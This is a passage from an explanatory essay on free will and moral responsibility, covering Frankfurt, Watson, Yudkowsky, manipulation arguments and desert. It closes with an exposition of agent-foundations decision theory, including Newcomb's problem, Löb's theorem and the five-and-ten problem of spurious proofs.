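- **The unwilling addict** wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the second desire to win. It loses, and he takes the drug against his will.
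- **The willing addict** is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him even if he hated it. But he takes the drug of his own free will and is responsible for doing so, because his wish to be moved by the craving is also at work.
- **The wanton** has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt denied that such a creature is a person.

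The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real addictions do not seem to be irresistible in this way, so these men are best treated as thought experiments.

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson asked why second-order volitions should have any special authority, since they are only more desires. Adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire but does not show which desire is the person's own. The unwilling addict could have a third-order desire to stop caring about his craving. If that desire needs support from a fourth-order one, the series never ends. If the series can stop at the third order, Frankfurt has to explain why it couldn't have stopped at the first.

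Frankfurt had anticipated the regress, and said that a person can identify *decisively* with a desire, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. He later compared making this commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it twice and is sure of the answer can stop without being arbitrary, though they could check again. This explains how the series can end, but the authority now comes from the commitment rather than the hierarchy.

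Watson instead distinguished what people want from what they value. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath without seeing any value in doing it. On Watson's account, people act unfreely when their desires move them against their values and they cannot prevent it. He later admitted that people sometimes wholeheartedly do what they don't think best, which makes values an imperfect guide to what is really theirs.

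### The addict and the sum of his motives

In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky writes that all the factors in your decision, "plus the dynamics governing their combination, are your will". He agrees with Watson that there is no extra chooser above a person's motives. On this view, a wish about one's desires is one more factor in the decision, with no special status.

But the unwilling addict's craving is also a factor, and the rule by which it outweighs his other motives is part of the dynamics. Taking the drug therefore seems to be as much his will as running into the orphanage was the woman's. No commenter seems to have raised this objection with Yudkowsky, though one, Tiiba, called a kleptomaniac "a prisoner of his own body" in a comment on *Possibility and Could-ness*.

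A supporter could first appeal to uncertainty, since an experienced addict may know that he will take the drug. But people can overestimate or underestimate their own strength. In the encyclopedia's example, Fred feels that he can resist a cigarette, but he can't. His sister Fanny feels too weak to resist one, though she could with a little effort. So uncertainty about what one will do is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom.

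A better answer starts from Yudkowsky's remark that no single neuron could control your choice in spite of all the others. We can write a decision as a function of the person's motives:

action = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ).

For most people, changes in many of these motives can change the result. Someone who likes wine with dinner will do without it if she has to drive home. For the unwilling addict, once the craving *x*₁ is strong enough, *f* gives "take the drug" whatever the values of *x*₂ to *x*ₙ. All his motives are still his, but they no longer combine to produce the decision. A supporter could therefore say that a person acts unfreely when one motive determines the act regardless of the others, and the others together would have led to a different act.

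This test needs no hierarchy, and it gives plausible results in most of the cases so far. By this test, Luke and the unwilling addict are unfree, while the willing addict acts freely because his other motives also favour the drug. The woman at the orphanage acts freely because her sympathy would have given way to a strong enough reason. Someone who puts off writing a review also acts freely if they would finish it for a large enough fee.

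The test goes wrong with Martin Luther if his conscience would have made him refuse to recant whatever else he wanted, while his fear and his wish for a quiet life favoured recanting. By that test, his conscience is in the same class as the addict's craving. Frankfurt can say that Luther wanted to be moved by his conscience, and Watson that it expressed what he valued. Yudkowsky could also give morals a special standing, but he would then have to explain why some factors in a decision represent the person more than others do. He avoids that question by calling all of them the person's will.

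## Ultimate origin, manipulation and blame

The woman at the orphanage did not choose the parents who taught her to help strangers. Even if all her motives together are her will, as Yudkowsky claims, she did not give herself those motives. Many incompatibilists conclude that the rescue did not really originate in her. Frankfurt's example doesn't settle this, because Black's device doesn't change where Jones's decision came from.

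### Many causes, none of them the true one

In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky responds to the suggestion that the woman's parents made the decision for her, since she would have stayed outside if they had raised her differently. He answers that a different person would then have stood there and decided differently, and that her present state screens off her upbringing. But his main point is that no event has a single true cause. Every asteroid big enough to reach the ground could have prevented the assassination of John F. Kennedy by landing on Lee Harvey Oswald in time. The woman's decision, her parents and natural selection all caused the rescue, and naming one does not rule out the others.

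He treats the superhero comics she read as a child the same way. Their writers may have helped make her someone who would run in. But they never pictured this fire or agonised over whether to enter it, so they did not make her decision.

This argument works against anyone who thinks that an upbringing takes the place of a decision, but few libertarians need to think so. Kane accepts that people's pasts shape their choices, and requires only that some of the choices that formed their characters were not settled by anything earlier. One reader complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, because believers in free will do not claim to have willed their own birth.

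Yudkowsky is more persuasive about why people believe in an ultimate source. Someone with half an hour to decide might examine each motive in turn and find that none forces the decision. To use invented numbers, suppose fear counts 6 against going in, while sympathy, duty and the prospect of shame count 4, 3 and 2 in favour. None of these three outweighs the fear alone, but together they do, by 9 to 6. Someone who doesn't add them up will think that something else must have made the decision, and may call it free will.

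### Writing yourself from nothing

Yudkowsky uses a comparison with novelists to show what ultimate origin would require. He writes stories about a character called Brennan, and he controls what Brennan does, what Brennan is like and everything that happened to him. Having this "Author" control over oneself would not be enough for ultimate origin, because Yudkowsky did not choose his reasons for writing Brennan that way. An ultimate source would need "Author*" control, which means writing one's whole existence without that existence having already influenced the writing.

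Even with a time machine, a person could not be her own ultimate origin. Suppose Jane travels back, builds herself out of atoms and supervises her own childhood. She controls her past, but that past has already shaped the Jane who travels back, and nothing she did explains why the loop contains her and not somebody else. Yudkowsky thinks Author* control over a single decision is just as impossible, because the decision has to come from beliefs and values that have causes of their own.

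The philosopher Galen Strawson had made this impossibility the centre of an argument against moral responsibility. His Basic Argument, in one of the versions he gave in "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994), runs roughly as follows:

1. You do what you do, in any situation, because of the way you are.
2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for the way you are, at least in the mental respects that matter.
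3. To be truly responsible for the way you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way and made yourself so.
4. You could make that choice only if you already had values and preferences to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, you must be truly responsible for having those values and preferences.
6. For that, you must have chosen them as well, by the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
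7. Nobody can complete such a series, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible to call eternal torment in hell a just punishment, an idea one can understand without believing in hell. His argument does not assume determinism. If chance formed part of your character, you did not choose that part either, so Yudkowsky's requiredism does not answer Strawson's argument.

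Yudkowsky and Strawson agree that nobody can create themselves, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Yudkowsky reasons that the feeling of choosing freely could never have been evidence of being an ultimate source, so it makes no sense to read that meaning into the feeling and then call the feeling false. Strawson thinks the feeling already has that meaning. In his example, you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake when you see someone on the shop steps collecting for famine relief. What you do next seems completely up to you, in a way that makes you radically responsible for it, and Strawson thinks it will still seem so if you believe in determinism. He gets some support from the studies in which people judged that their experience of choice did not fit with determinism, though the questions were about alternatives, not self-creation.

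Compatibilists usually reject the second step. A mathematician proves a theorem because of talent and training that she did not choose, and the proof is still hers. Strawson can reply that deserving credit for a proof is very different from deserving hell. His second step looks compelling for responsibility that severe but much weaker for ordinary credit, so the argument may be sound about deserving hell and irrelevant to whether the mathematician deserves credit.

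A condition can matter even if it is logically impossible to meet. Suppose a university offered a prize for finding the largest prime number. There is no such number, so nobody could earn the prize, but that wouldn't entitle whoever had found the largest prime so far to the money. Similarly, if some punishments are fair only for people who created themselves, then those punishments are never fair. Yudkowsky's argument about the feeling of freedom doesn't address that possibility.

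### Lenin and the alien

Two days before that essay, Yudkowsky published *Causality and Moral Responsibility*, where he makes his boldest claims about blame. He argues that a Lego machine built to add numbers really adds them, even though it is deterministic and someone designed it to add. He then describes two slightly different versions of a man called John, both torn between fear and duty outside the burning orphanage. One runs away, and the other goes in and saves a toddler. For Yudkowsky, this is the essence of moral responsibility, and it makes no difference whether John's decision was deterministic or whether an alien planned it when building him.

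The principle behind this is that only what plays a role in your brain should affect your responsibility. If an alien assembled you five minutes ago, but you are physically identical to the person natural selection and a childhood would have produced, you are just as responsible as that person. Yudkowsky accepts that if an alien had created Lenin knowing that he would enslave millions, Lenin would still be a jerk, and the alien "would be a bigger jerk". He makes an exception only for an alien mechanism that overrides Lenin's decisions.

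Blaming both is not odd. When a client hires a killer, the client's guilt does not reduce the killer's. The comparison with addition is weaker, because whether a machine is adding depends only on what it does now, while some properties depend on the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives the examples of a sunburn, which has to come from the sun, and a genuine dollar bill, which has to come from the government. Even a perfect copy of a dollar bill is counterfeit. Yudkowsky assumes that responsibility is like addition rather than money, but compatibilists disagree with one another about this.

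A commenter on the Lenin essay objected that even compatibilists tend to distinguish an act with a deviant history, such as implantation or manipulation, from one that is merely determined, and that Yudkowsky had treated the two as the same. Philosophers who think there is no relevant difference are usually incompatibilists. The commenter was right about the danger. Once Yudkowsky grants that Lenin's history makes no difference, an opponent who persuades people that the alien's Lenin is not to blame can conclude that the real Lenin is not to blame either.

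### Four cases and a zygote

Manipulation arguments start with a case in which someone meets every condition compatibilists set for responsibility, but only because somebody else arranged it. The first premise is that this person is not responsible. The second is that an ordinary person in a deterministic world is no different in any relevant way. The conclusion is that determinism rules out responsibility. The philosophers who developed these arguments were not writing about Yudkowsky.

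Derk Pereboom's version, from *Living Without Free Will* (2001), concerns Professor Plum, who murders Ms White for his own advantage. Plum acts in character, approves of the desire that moves him, and would have held back for some strong enough reasons. His history differs from case to case:

- **Case 1:** neuroscientists control his brain by radio and produce his reasoning from moment to moment.
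- **Case 2:** neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and then left him alone.
- **Case 3:** his family and community trained him so rigorously as a child that he reasons in the same selfish way.
- **Case 4:** he grew up normally in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes made him selfish.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in case 1. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next. He thinks the best explanation of the earlier verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined the murder, which is also true in case 4.

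Yudkowsky would call Plum guilty in cases 2, 3 and 4. He can treat case 1 as an example of his exception, and screening off gives him a reason to separate it from the others. In case 2, the neuroscientists are long gone, and if you had a complete description of the adult Plum and his surroundings, knowing what they did would not help you predict his actions. In case 1 they are still sending signals, so a description of Plum alone is not enough to predict what he will do next.

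Pereboom later changed case 1 in a way that removes this advantage. In the new version, the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes him selfish enough to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise, but his own brain does the reasoning after the button is pressed, so by Yudkowsky's principle he is fully to blame. A reader of the Lenin essay raised the same worry, asking what happens if an alien adjusts the mind of an *existing* person. The reader considered saying that the adjusted person is someone new, who bears the responsibility, but thought this a bit of a stretch.

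Pereboom attributes these verdicts to determinism, but in the first two cases people may be reacting to the neuroscientists instead. In 2015 Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw reported that people blame a manipulated wrongdoer less when the manipulator intended the wrongdoing. To address this objection, Pereboom asks readers to imagine that a machine formed by accident does the same things to Plum's brain. Many people still hesitate to blame Plum, though probably with less confidence.

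Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), comes closest to Yudkowsky's alien. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which arrangement of atoms in a zygote will grow into a person who brings it about, and she assembles that zygote in a woman's body. The child, Ernie, grows up to be rational and self-controlled. Thirty years later he deliberates, judges that the act that will bring about the event is best, and performs it. If Ernie is not responsible, and if his zygote does not differ in any relevant way from any other in a deterministic world, then nobody in such a world is responsible. Mele does not take a side on compatibilism.

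Diana's case also shows the limits of Yudkowsky's reply about comic books. He said the comics' writers had not made the woman's decision because they had never pictured the scene or its consequences, but Diana pictured both. He can still say that Ernie did the deliberating, which in his view is enough to make the decision Ernie's.

### Accepting the verdict or requiring a history

Some compatibilists agree with Yudkowsky. In a 2002 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt wrote that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is morally responsible for the choices that result from it. He argued that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether those circumstances include another person's designs.

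Michael McKenna defended this reply in 2008 by working through Pereboom's cases in reverse. He argues that someone with no settled view about determinism should not begin by assuming that Plum lacks responsibility in case 4. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, that person should not be sure about case 1 either. McKenna also reminds readers that the Plum of case 1 is supposed to have a normal inner life, with affections, regrets and moral beliefs, which is easy to forget when imagining a man under radio control. Pereboom replies that the cases reveal causes we usually overlook, and that an open-minded person ought to learn from them. Neither is likely to convince the other. But McKenna needs to show only that Plum's innocence is not obvious, whereas Yudkowsky asserts that Lenin is guilty, which needs its own argument.

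Other compatibilists hold people responsible only for acts with the right history. Fischer and Ravizza argue in their 1998 book that the process behind an act must be the person's own, and that people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it. Children begin to do this as they learn from experience that their choices affect the world and come to accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Plum never took responsibility for the selfish reasoning that the button had just produced, so Fischer and Ravizza can excuse him.

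They cannot excuse Ernie so easily, because he had a normal childhood and took responsibility in the normal way. Fischer accepts that Ernie is responsible. Compatibilists of both kinds can therefore agree with Yudkowsky about Lenin, provided the alien made him as a baby.

Compatibilists disagree about whether a person with no past can be responsible. In a 2004 paper, McKenna described Suzie Instant, whom a god creates as an adult with the memories and character of a woman who has lived an ordinary life. Fischer and Ravizza's account implies that she is not yet responsible, because she has had no time to take responsibility for anything. McKenna defends the view that she could be, and Yudkowsky in effect does the same with his example of a person whom an alien assembled five minutes ago. The case supports their view. If Suzie watched a child drown because she did not want to spoil her shoes,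 most people would be appalled at *her*, and learning that her memories were false would not obviously change that.

The case of Plum and the button is harder for a view that looks only at the present. It is natural to say that the neuroscientists wronged Plum by destroying his concern for other people, and that holding him responsible would harm him further. Yudkowsky could agree that they wronged Plum and still blame the man Plum had become for killing White, but he never discusses someone whose character used to be different.

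### Werking on what free will was for

Kip Werking, the reader who complained that nobody had ever doubted people's local control, had distinguished "actual control" from "novelist control" in an unpublished draft paper. Yudkowsky agreed that this was probably the paper he had half remembered when he wrote about Author* control. Werking accepted that no one could have such control, but objected that people wanted free will as protection from an outside maker. He said they were troubled by the thought that circumstances had fixed their whole lives before they were born. He argued that people are terrified by the idea of an alien who made them five seconds ago with a desire to pick up an apple, and that nobody ever marvelled at the power to act on such a desire and decided to call it free will.

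Yudkowsky answered that an alien, unlike physics, is frightening because it is a new player with its own plans and far more power than you, so you have to worry about what it will do next. He put natural selection between the two, since evolution gives people impulses that work against their own aims but cannot plan against them. He also objected to the word "before". He wrote that a person's future is fixed, but that one might as well say the past is fixed fifty years after one's birth.

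Werking was not satisfied. He argued that *you* had not fixed the future, whether an alien, a god or the earlier state of the world had done so. He added that by "fixed" he meant a condition that already holds before your birth, not an event in which something does the fixing.

Yudkowsky is right that part of the horror comes from the alien's intentions, and the study by Phillips and Shaw fits this. His point about time is weaker. In a deterministic world with reversible laws, the future implies the past as strictly as the past implies the future, but Yudkowsky also holds that causes run only one way. The woman's parents, unlike the rescued child, helped produce her sympathy. Someone worried about where her character came from is asking about causes, so the symmetry does not address the worry.

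Werking's history of the concept of free will is too narrow. Another reader pointed out that courts annul contracts that people did not sign of their own free will, and that this has nothing to do with fate. Werking admitted that he had no data on what people mean by free will, and said that data might eventually settle the question. In the later survey of 20 countries, participants tended to blame a wrongdoer who was not the ultimate source of his act, which suggests that people do not apply Werking's standard consistently.

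### What blaming someone involves

*Causality and Moral Responsibility* describes what it is like to bear responsibility. A person facing a dilemma knows her duties, doesn't yet know what she will do, and feels that she might condemn or redeem herself. One commenter replied that the essay never explains why she is "duty-bound". Another thought it left out other people, and argued that you feel guilty about dropping litter because somebody once shamed you for it, and would feel nothing if wolves had raised you.

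P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, had built a theory of responsibility on such dealings between people. In "Freedom and Resentment" he discussed what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation, forgiveness and guilt. These are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way.

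Strawson thought we suspend the reactive attitudes in two sorts of situation. Sometimes the act did not show ill will, because the person slipped or did not know. At other times the person is a small child or seriously deranged, and we take an "objective" attitude, seeing them as someone to manage, treat or train. Determinism does not imply that everybody always slips, or that everybody is deranged. Strawson also doubted that people could give up the reactive attitudes altogether, even if some theory implied that they should.

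This would give Yudkowsky a reason for his verdict on Lenin. If blame responds to the ill will or indifference in what someone does, an alien's part in creating the man does not make his attitude to his victims any kinder. But a person's history does affect how others react to him. Gary Watson discussed Robert Alton Harris, who murdered two boys with astonishing callousness, and set newspaper reports of the crime beside an account of Harris's life, which had consisted almost entirely of cruelty, abuse and detention. That history does not make Harris any less callous, yet readers who learn about his childhood often feel something else alongside their anger. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay reported the same about the John who runs away from the fire, saying that after picturing what had made John a coward, they could be sad but no longer honestly angry.

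Fischer and Ravizza's theory adds an account of the capacities that make someone a fit target for these attitudes. They require only moderate responsiveness to reasons. The process behind the act must *recognise* reasons in a pattern that others can understand, including some moral reasons, and it must be able to *act* on at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise. The requirement on acting is weaker because otherwise nobody would be responsible for weakness of will.

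Mele argued that this requirement is too weak. A milder version of Luke might run out of a burning house but be unable to bring himself to go next door for his daughter's wedding. He recognises that the wedding is a good reason to go, and he would act on one reason, the fire, so the theory seems to make him responsible for missing the wedding. The test that separated Luke from Nora, whether any strong enough reason would get them out of the house, has the same fault. A better test would measure how strong the reason has to be compared with what the person thinks is at stake.

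The requirement to recognise *moral* reasons matters in Lenin's case because, as one commenter suggested, he may have thought he was doing right. Susan Wolf described a similar difficulty in 1987 with the case of JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up admiring his father and later has people tortured on a whim. JoJo fully endorses his own values, but his upbringing may have left him unable to see that they are wrong, and Wolf concludes that he is not responsible. She has also questioned whether praise requires the same capacities as blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* mentions other differences, such as that minor wrongs may earn blame while minimal decency seldom earns praise. Yudkowsky moves from a heroic rescuer to a tyrant as if one account obviously covered both.

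Neither reactive attitudes nor responsiveness to reasons settles whether anyone has basic desert. *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility* (2016) treats retributive desert, which would justify making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, as the issue of central importance. Gregg Caruso and Daniel Dennett debated it in *Just Deserts* (2021). Caruso argues that factors beyond our control ultimately produce what we are and do, so nobody ever has basic desert. Dennett also rejects retribution, but he wants to keep an everyday kind of desert. He argues that a society needs rules and penalties for people to live together and trust each other, and that competent adults who accept the benefits deserve the penalty when they break the rules. In this sense, a footballer who fouls an opponent deserves to have a free kick awarded against him, although the rule exists for the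 sake of the game.

Caruso replies that Dennett has conceded the main point, because penalties justified by the good effects of the system are not a matter of basic desert. He would deal with dangerous criminals as we deal with people in quarantine. We may confine someone who has a deadly infection through no fault of their own, but no more harshly than safety requires, and we ought to work on the causes of the disease. Dennett thinks that a society without deserved punishment would lose the respect for law that holds it together.

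Dennett and Caruso also disagree about luck. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett compared life to a marathon with a staggered start, where a few yards' advantage doesn't matter because so much else happens along the way. Caruso answers that early advantages and disadvantages tend to grow. A child who starts in poverty may get worse schooling, which leads to worse work. The evidence on inequality favours Caruso, though Dennett can say that most people still become competent enough for the rules to apply to them.

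Yudkowsky called Lenin a "jerk", which is a weaker judgment than saying that he deserved to suffer. In 1996 Watson distinguished between an act being *attributable* to someone, meaning that it shows what the person is like, and the person being *accountable* for it, meaning that others may fairly impose sanctions. Lenin's cruelty is attributable to him regardless of who made him, and Yudkowsky's argument supports this well. Caruso could accept the whole argument and still oppose making Lenin suffer when it would do nobody any good.

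## Programs that reason about their own choices: the five-and-ten problem

The travel program works out what would follow if it output "taxi", though it will always output "train". This causes no trouble, because the programmer gave it a list of what each action leads to, and the list does not describe the program itself. But a program that has a complete description of a world containing it may be able to prove that it will output "train". Supposing that it outputs "taxi" would then contradict something it can prove, and it would no longer be clear what follows.

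This puzzle belongs to agent foundations, the part of alignment research that seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they should decide. Readers of the essays took it up within about two years, while trying to build on Yudkowsky's account of "could". The failures they found were in their own formal models, so applying them to the essays takes a further argument.

### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

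Much of this work started from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor and two boxes. In the usual version, the open box holds $1,000. The closed box already holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
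| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory, the standard academic view, recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't affect what is already in the closed box and taking both gives you $1,000 more whatever that box contains. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

Yudkowsky takes one box in Newcomb's problem. He summarised his reasons in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) and presented the theory more fully in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). If a calculator on Mars and another on Venus both multiply 123 by 456, you can know exactly how both work without having worked out the answer. If you then learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you will expect the same on Venus, though neither affects the other. A standard causal diagram can't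 represent this, because once you know the starting state of both machines, it treats whatever you still don't know about one as unrelated to the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each calculator.

He treats decisions the same way. Your choice is the result of a computation, and the predictor's forecast depends on that same result. To work out what would happen if you took one box, you change the result at that node, which changes both your act and the forecast. Taking one box then gives $1,000,000, and taking both gives $1,000.

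Yudkowsky says that timeless decision theory was already the "hidden background" to the essays. In *Causality and Moral Responsibility* he had written that a person's upbringing determines who faces a decision, but the decision is up to that person. In the theory's terms, this means holding a computation's starting state fixed and varying its output. So the theory followed the essays only in order of publication. He also claims that anyone who reads the essays and then states the theory explicitly will no longer be confused about free will.

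That claim is too strong even if we leave basic desert aside. Yudkowsky admits that he can't yet say in general how to draw diagrams containing computations that depend on one another or are only partly alike. Soares and Fallenstein describe what is missing in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015). A program would have to recognise its own algorithm in an opponent even if the opponent was written in another programming language. It would also have to work out how changing one algorithm's output affects others that merely resemble it.

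A later comment on LessWrong also connects the essays with decision theory. It describes Asher, who drives past a cliff on the way to work and seems both able and unable to swerve off it. The commenter thinks it would be giving up too early to define two senses of "could" and say that each intuition is right in its own sense. Someone who kept both intuitions might reach Yudkowsky's position on free will and then invent functional decision theory, the successor to timeless decision theory. A reply added that we need a third sense, in which Asher *counterfactually* could drive off the cliff. That sense has proved the hardest to define.

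### Slepnev's program

In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, proposed a definition of "could" for a program with no uncertainty. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010), a deterministic program called world() runs another called agent() and returns a payoff. The agent can read the source code of both programs.

For Newcomb's problem, agent() returns 1 to take the closed box alone and 2 to take both. The world program puts 0 in the closed box if agent() returns 2, and 1,000,000 otherwise. It then pays out the contents of the closed box, plus 1,000 if agent() returns 2. The prediction is another run of agent(), so it can't be wrong.

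The agent searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if agent() = *a*, then world() = *u*". It then returns the action with the largest *u* it has found. Two short proofs need only the code of world():

agent() = 1 → world() = 1,000,000

agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000

The agent therefore returns 1. The arrow has the same weak meaning as the ⊃ in van Inwagen's consequence argument, so a statement of this form is true whenever its first part is false. Because the agent returns 1, the first part of the second statement is false, which makes that statement true. The agent acts on the first statement, and doing so makes its first part true.

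Although anything follows from a contradiction, the false supposition doesn't spoil the comparison if the proof system proves only truths and the search is long enough. Under those conditions, the agent finds only one payoff for taking both boxes, $1,000. Suppose it could also prove that taking both boxes pays $7. The payoff can't be both $7 and $1,000, so it would follow that the agent doesn't take both boxes. Then "if agent() = 2, world() = 5,000,000" would also be provable, and the agent, which goes by the largest figure, would take both boxes. The system would therefore have proved something false, that the agent doesn't take both boxes.

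Slepnev called this progress because he had started with deterministic programs and ended with a workable concept of "could". He traced the idea back to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, by way of Vladimir Nesov's work and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks a whole policy instead of a single act. In the comments he agreed that the post could be seen as formalising Yudkowsky's solution to free will, but said he would much rather not discuss free will there. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out that this kind of control is odd, because the agent controls the world program's output even though that program takes no input and its output is therefore one fixed number.

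One reader asked why the agent needs proofs, since it could replace each call to agent() with a fixed answer, run the world program for each answer and pick the one with the best result. Slepnev conceded that his method adds little in simple cases. It helps when the predictor runs a program that is written differently from the agent but always gives the same output. Substitution would leave that program unchanged, whereas an agent that searches for proofs can prove that the two outputs must match.

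Slepnev also warned that he had explained only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent reasoning this way about a different agent would "fail miserably". Another reader described how true statements could mislead the agent. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and the agent relies on a source of mathematical advice that gives it two statements: "if you take action 1, you get 1" and "if you take action 2, you get 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent never takes action 1.

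### A valid proof that ten dollars is worth nothing

The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can do this to itself. The agent has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and cares only about the money. In the informal version in LessWrong's wiki entry *5 and 10*, the agent reasons that it always picks the larger sum, so if it took the $5, then $5 would have to be more than $10, and therefore it should take the $5. That argument is obviously bad, but the formal version is worse because every step in it is valid.

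It relies on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express facts about programs and about its own proofs. Let □*P* now mean "PA proves *P*", not "*P* is logically necessary" as it did in van Inwagen's argument. Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □*P* → *P*, then PA proves *P*.

PA can prove □*P* → *P*, the statement that if *P* has a proof then *P* is true, only when it can also prove *P* itself. The proof uses a sentence *S* that means "if *S* is provable, then *P*". If *S* is provable, PA can prove both *S* and the fact that *S* is provable, so it can prove *P*. If PA also proves □*P* → *P*, then *P* is true. Therefore, if *S* is provable, then *P*, which is exactly what *S* states. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves *S*, and therefore *P*.

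Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give a simple agent that falls into the trap in *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), part of a series they wrote for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Let *A* be the note the agent takes and *U* the payoff. The world pays whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the five leads to some payoff *x* and taking the ten leads to some smaller payoff *y*. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let *P* be the statement

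(*A* = 5 → *U* = 5) and (*A* = 10 → *U* = 0).

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If □*P*, the agent finds a proof that the five pays more | The search is long enough |
| 2 | If □*P*, then *A* = 5 | Line 1 and the agent's code |
| 3 | If □*P*, then *U* = 5 | Line 2 and the world's code |
| 4 | If □*P*, then *A* = 5 → *U* = 5 | Line 3 |
| 5 | If □*P*, then *A* = 10 → *U* = 0 | Line 2, since "*A* = 10" is false |
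| 6 | □*P* → *P* | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | *P* | Line 6, by Löb's theorem |
| 8 | *A* = 5 | The agent finds the proof of *P* |

PA can carry out lines 1 to 6 because they depend only on the source code. The agent therefore proves *P* and takes the five, and a longer search would not change its choice.

The proof contains no mistake. The agent never takes the ten, so "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true in the weak sense of "if". "If it takes the ten, it gets $10" is true in the same sense, and the agent could have proved that too. It is also true in this sense that if Yudkowsky's man at the cliff edge steps off, he will fly. The agent needed to know what *would have* happened if it had taken the ten, and the weak "if" doesn't express that. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious.

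Spurious proofs are dangerous when they make an action look bad. The wiki entry also describes an agent that reasons that it will never take the five and, because a false statement implies anything, concludes that taking the five would bring an enormous payoff. If the agent acted on this conclusion, it would take the five and make its premise false, which can't happen if its proof system proves only truths. A spuriously low payoff isn't refuted this way, because the agent avoids the only action that would disprove it.

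### How the search for proofs goes wrong

Demski and Garrabrant's agent looks designed to fail because it takes the ten only by default, but an agent that treats the two actions more evenly can fail too. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent that goes through the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it tries $0 first for the ten and $5 first for the five. If PA proves that the agent won't take the ten, then PA also proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0. The agent will then record $0 for the ten and take the five. So if PA proves that the agent won't take the ten, the agent won't take it, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove that the agent won't take the ten.

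The argument works only if PA can prove facts about the order of the search, because it has to get from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof first". If PA could always make that step, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

Looking for the shortest proofs first helps in this example, because it is very easy to prove that the ten pays $10. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows how easily this protection fails, and credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing the problem. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before paying out the $10. The proof that the ten pays $10 has to follow the calculation, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof can skip the calculation, because it doesn't depend on what the world program does after an action the agent won't take. If the calculation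 ended in a payoff of $0 instead, taking the five would be correct, but the agent might still take it because of a spurious proof.

In Slepnev's main example, the agent gets its proofs from a separate program, checks each one, and acts on any valid proof that a certain action is best. The other program searches for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. So checking that every argument is valid does not protect an agent from whoever chooses the arguments. The earlier discussion of a superintelligence that shows you a proof of your own next act raised the same danger. *Pitfalls with Proofs*, a later LessWrong post, also discusses it. In the comments, its author explains that the statement to prove is that the agent takes a certain action *when someone shows it this very proof*.

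In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) traced the problem to the comparison between actions. An agent might act as soon as it can prove a statement of the form "if I take this action, I will get at least $7." Taking the action makes the "if" part true. A spurious proof therefore can't get the agent to take the five, because it would then receive only $5 and the proof system would have proved a falsehood. But an agent that has a fallback option and looks for something better needs to know how much the option it rejects would bring, and the problem comes back. This matters for Yudkowsky, who thinks that choosing consists largely in such comparisons.

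### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a fix, which Slepnev published in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and the agent uses it to find out whether a statement has a proof. The agent then follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
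2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves would follow.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is called playing chicken with the universe, after the driving contest in which the first to swerve loses. If PA proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would take it, and the proved statement would be false. So if PA proves only truths, it never proves that statement, and the first step is never triggered.

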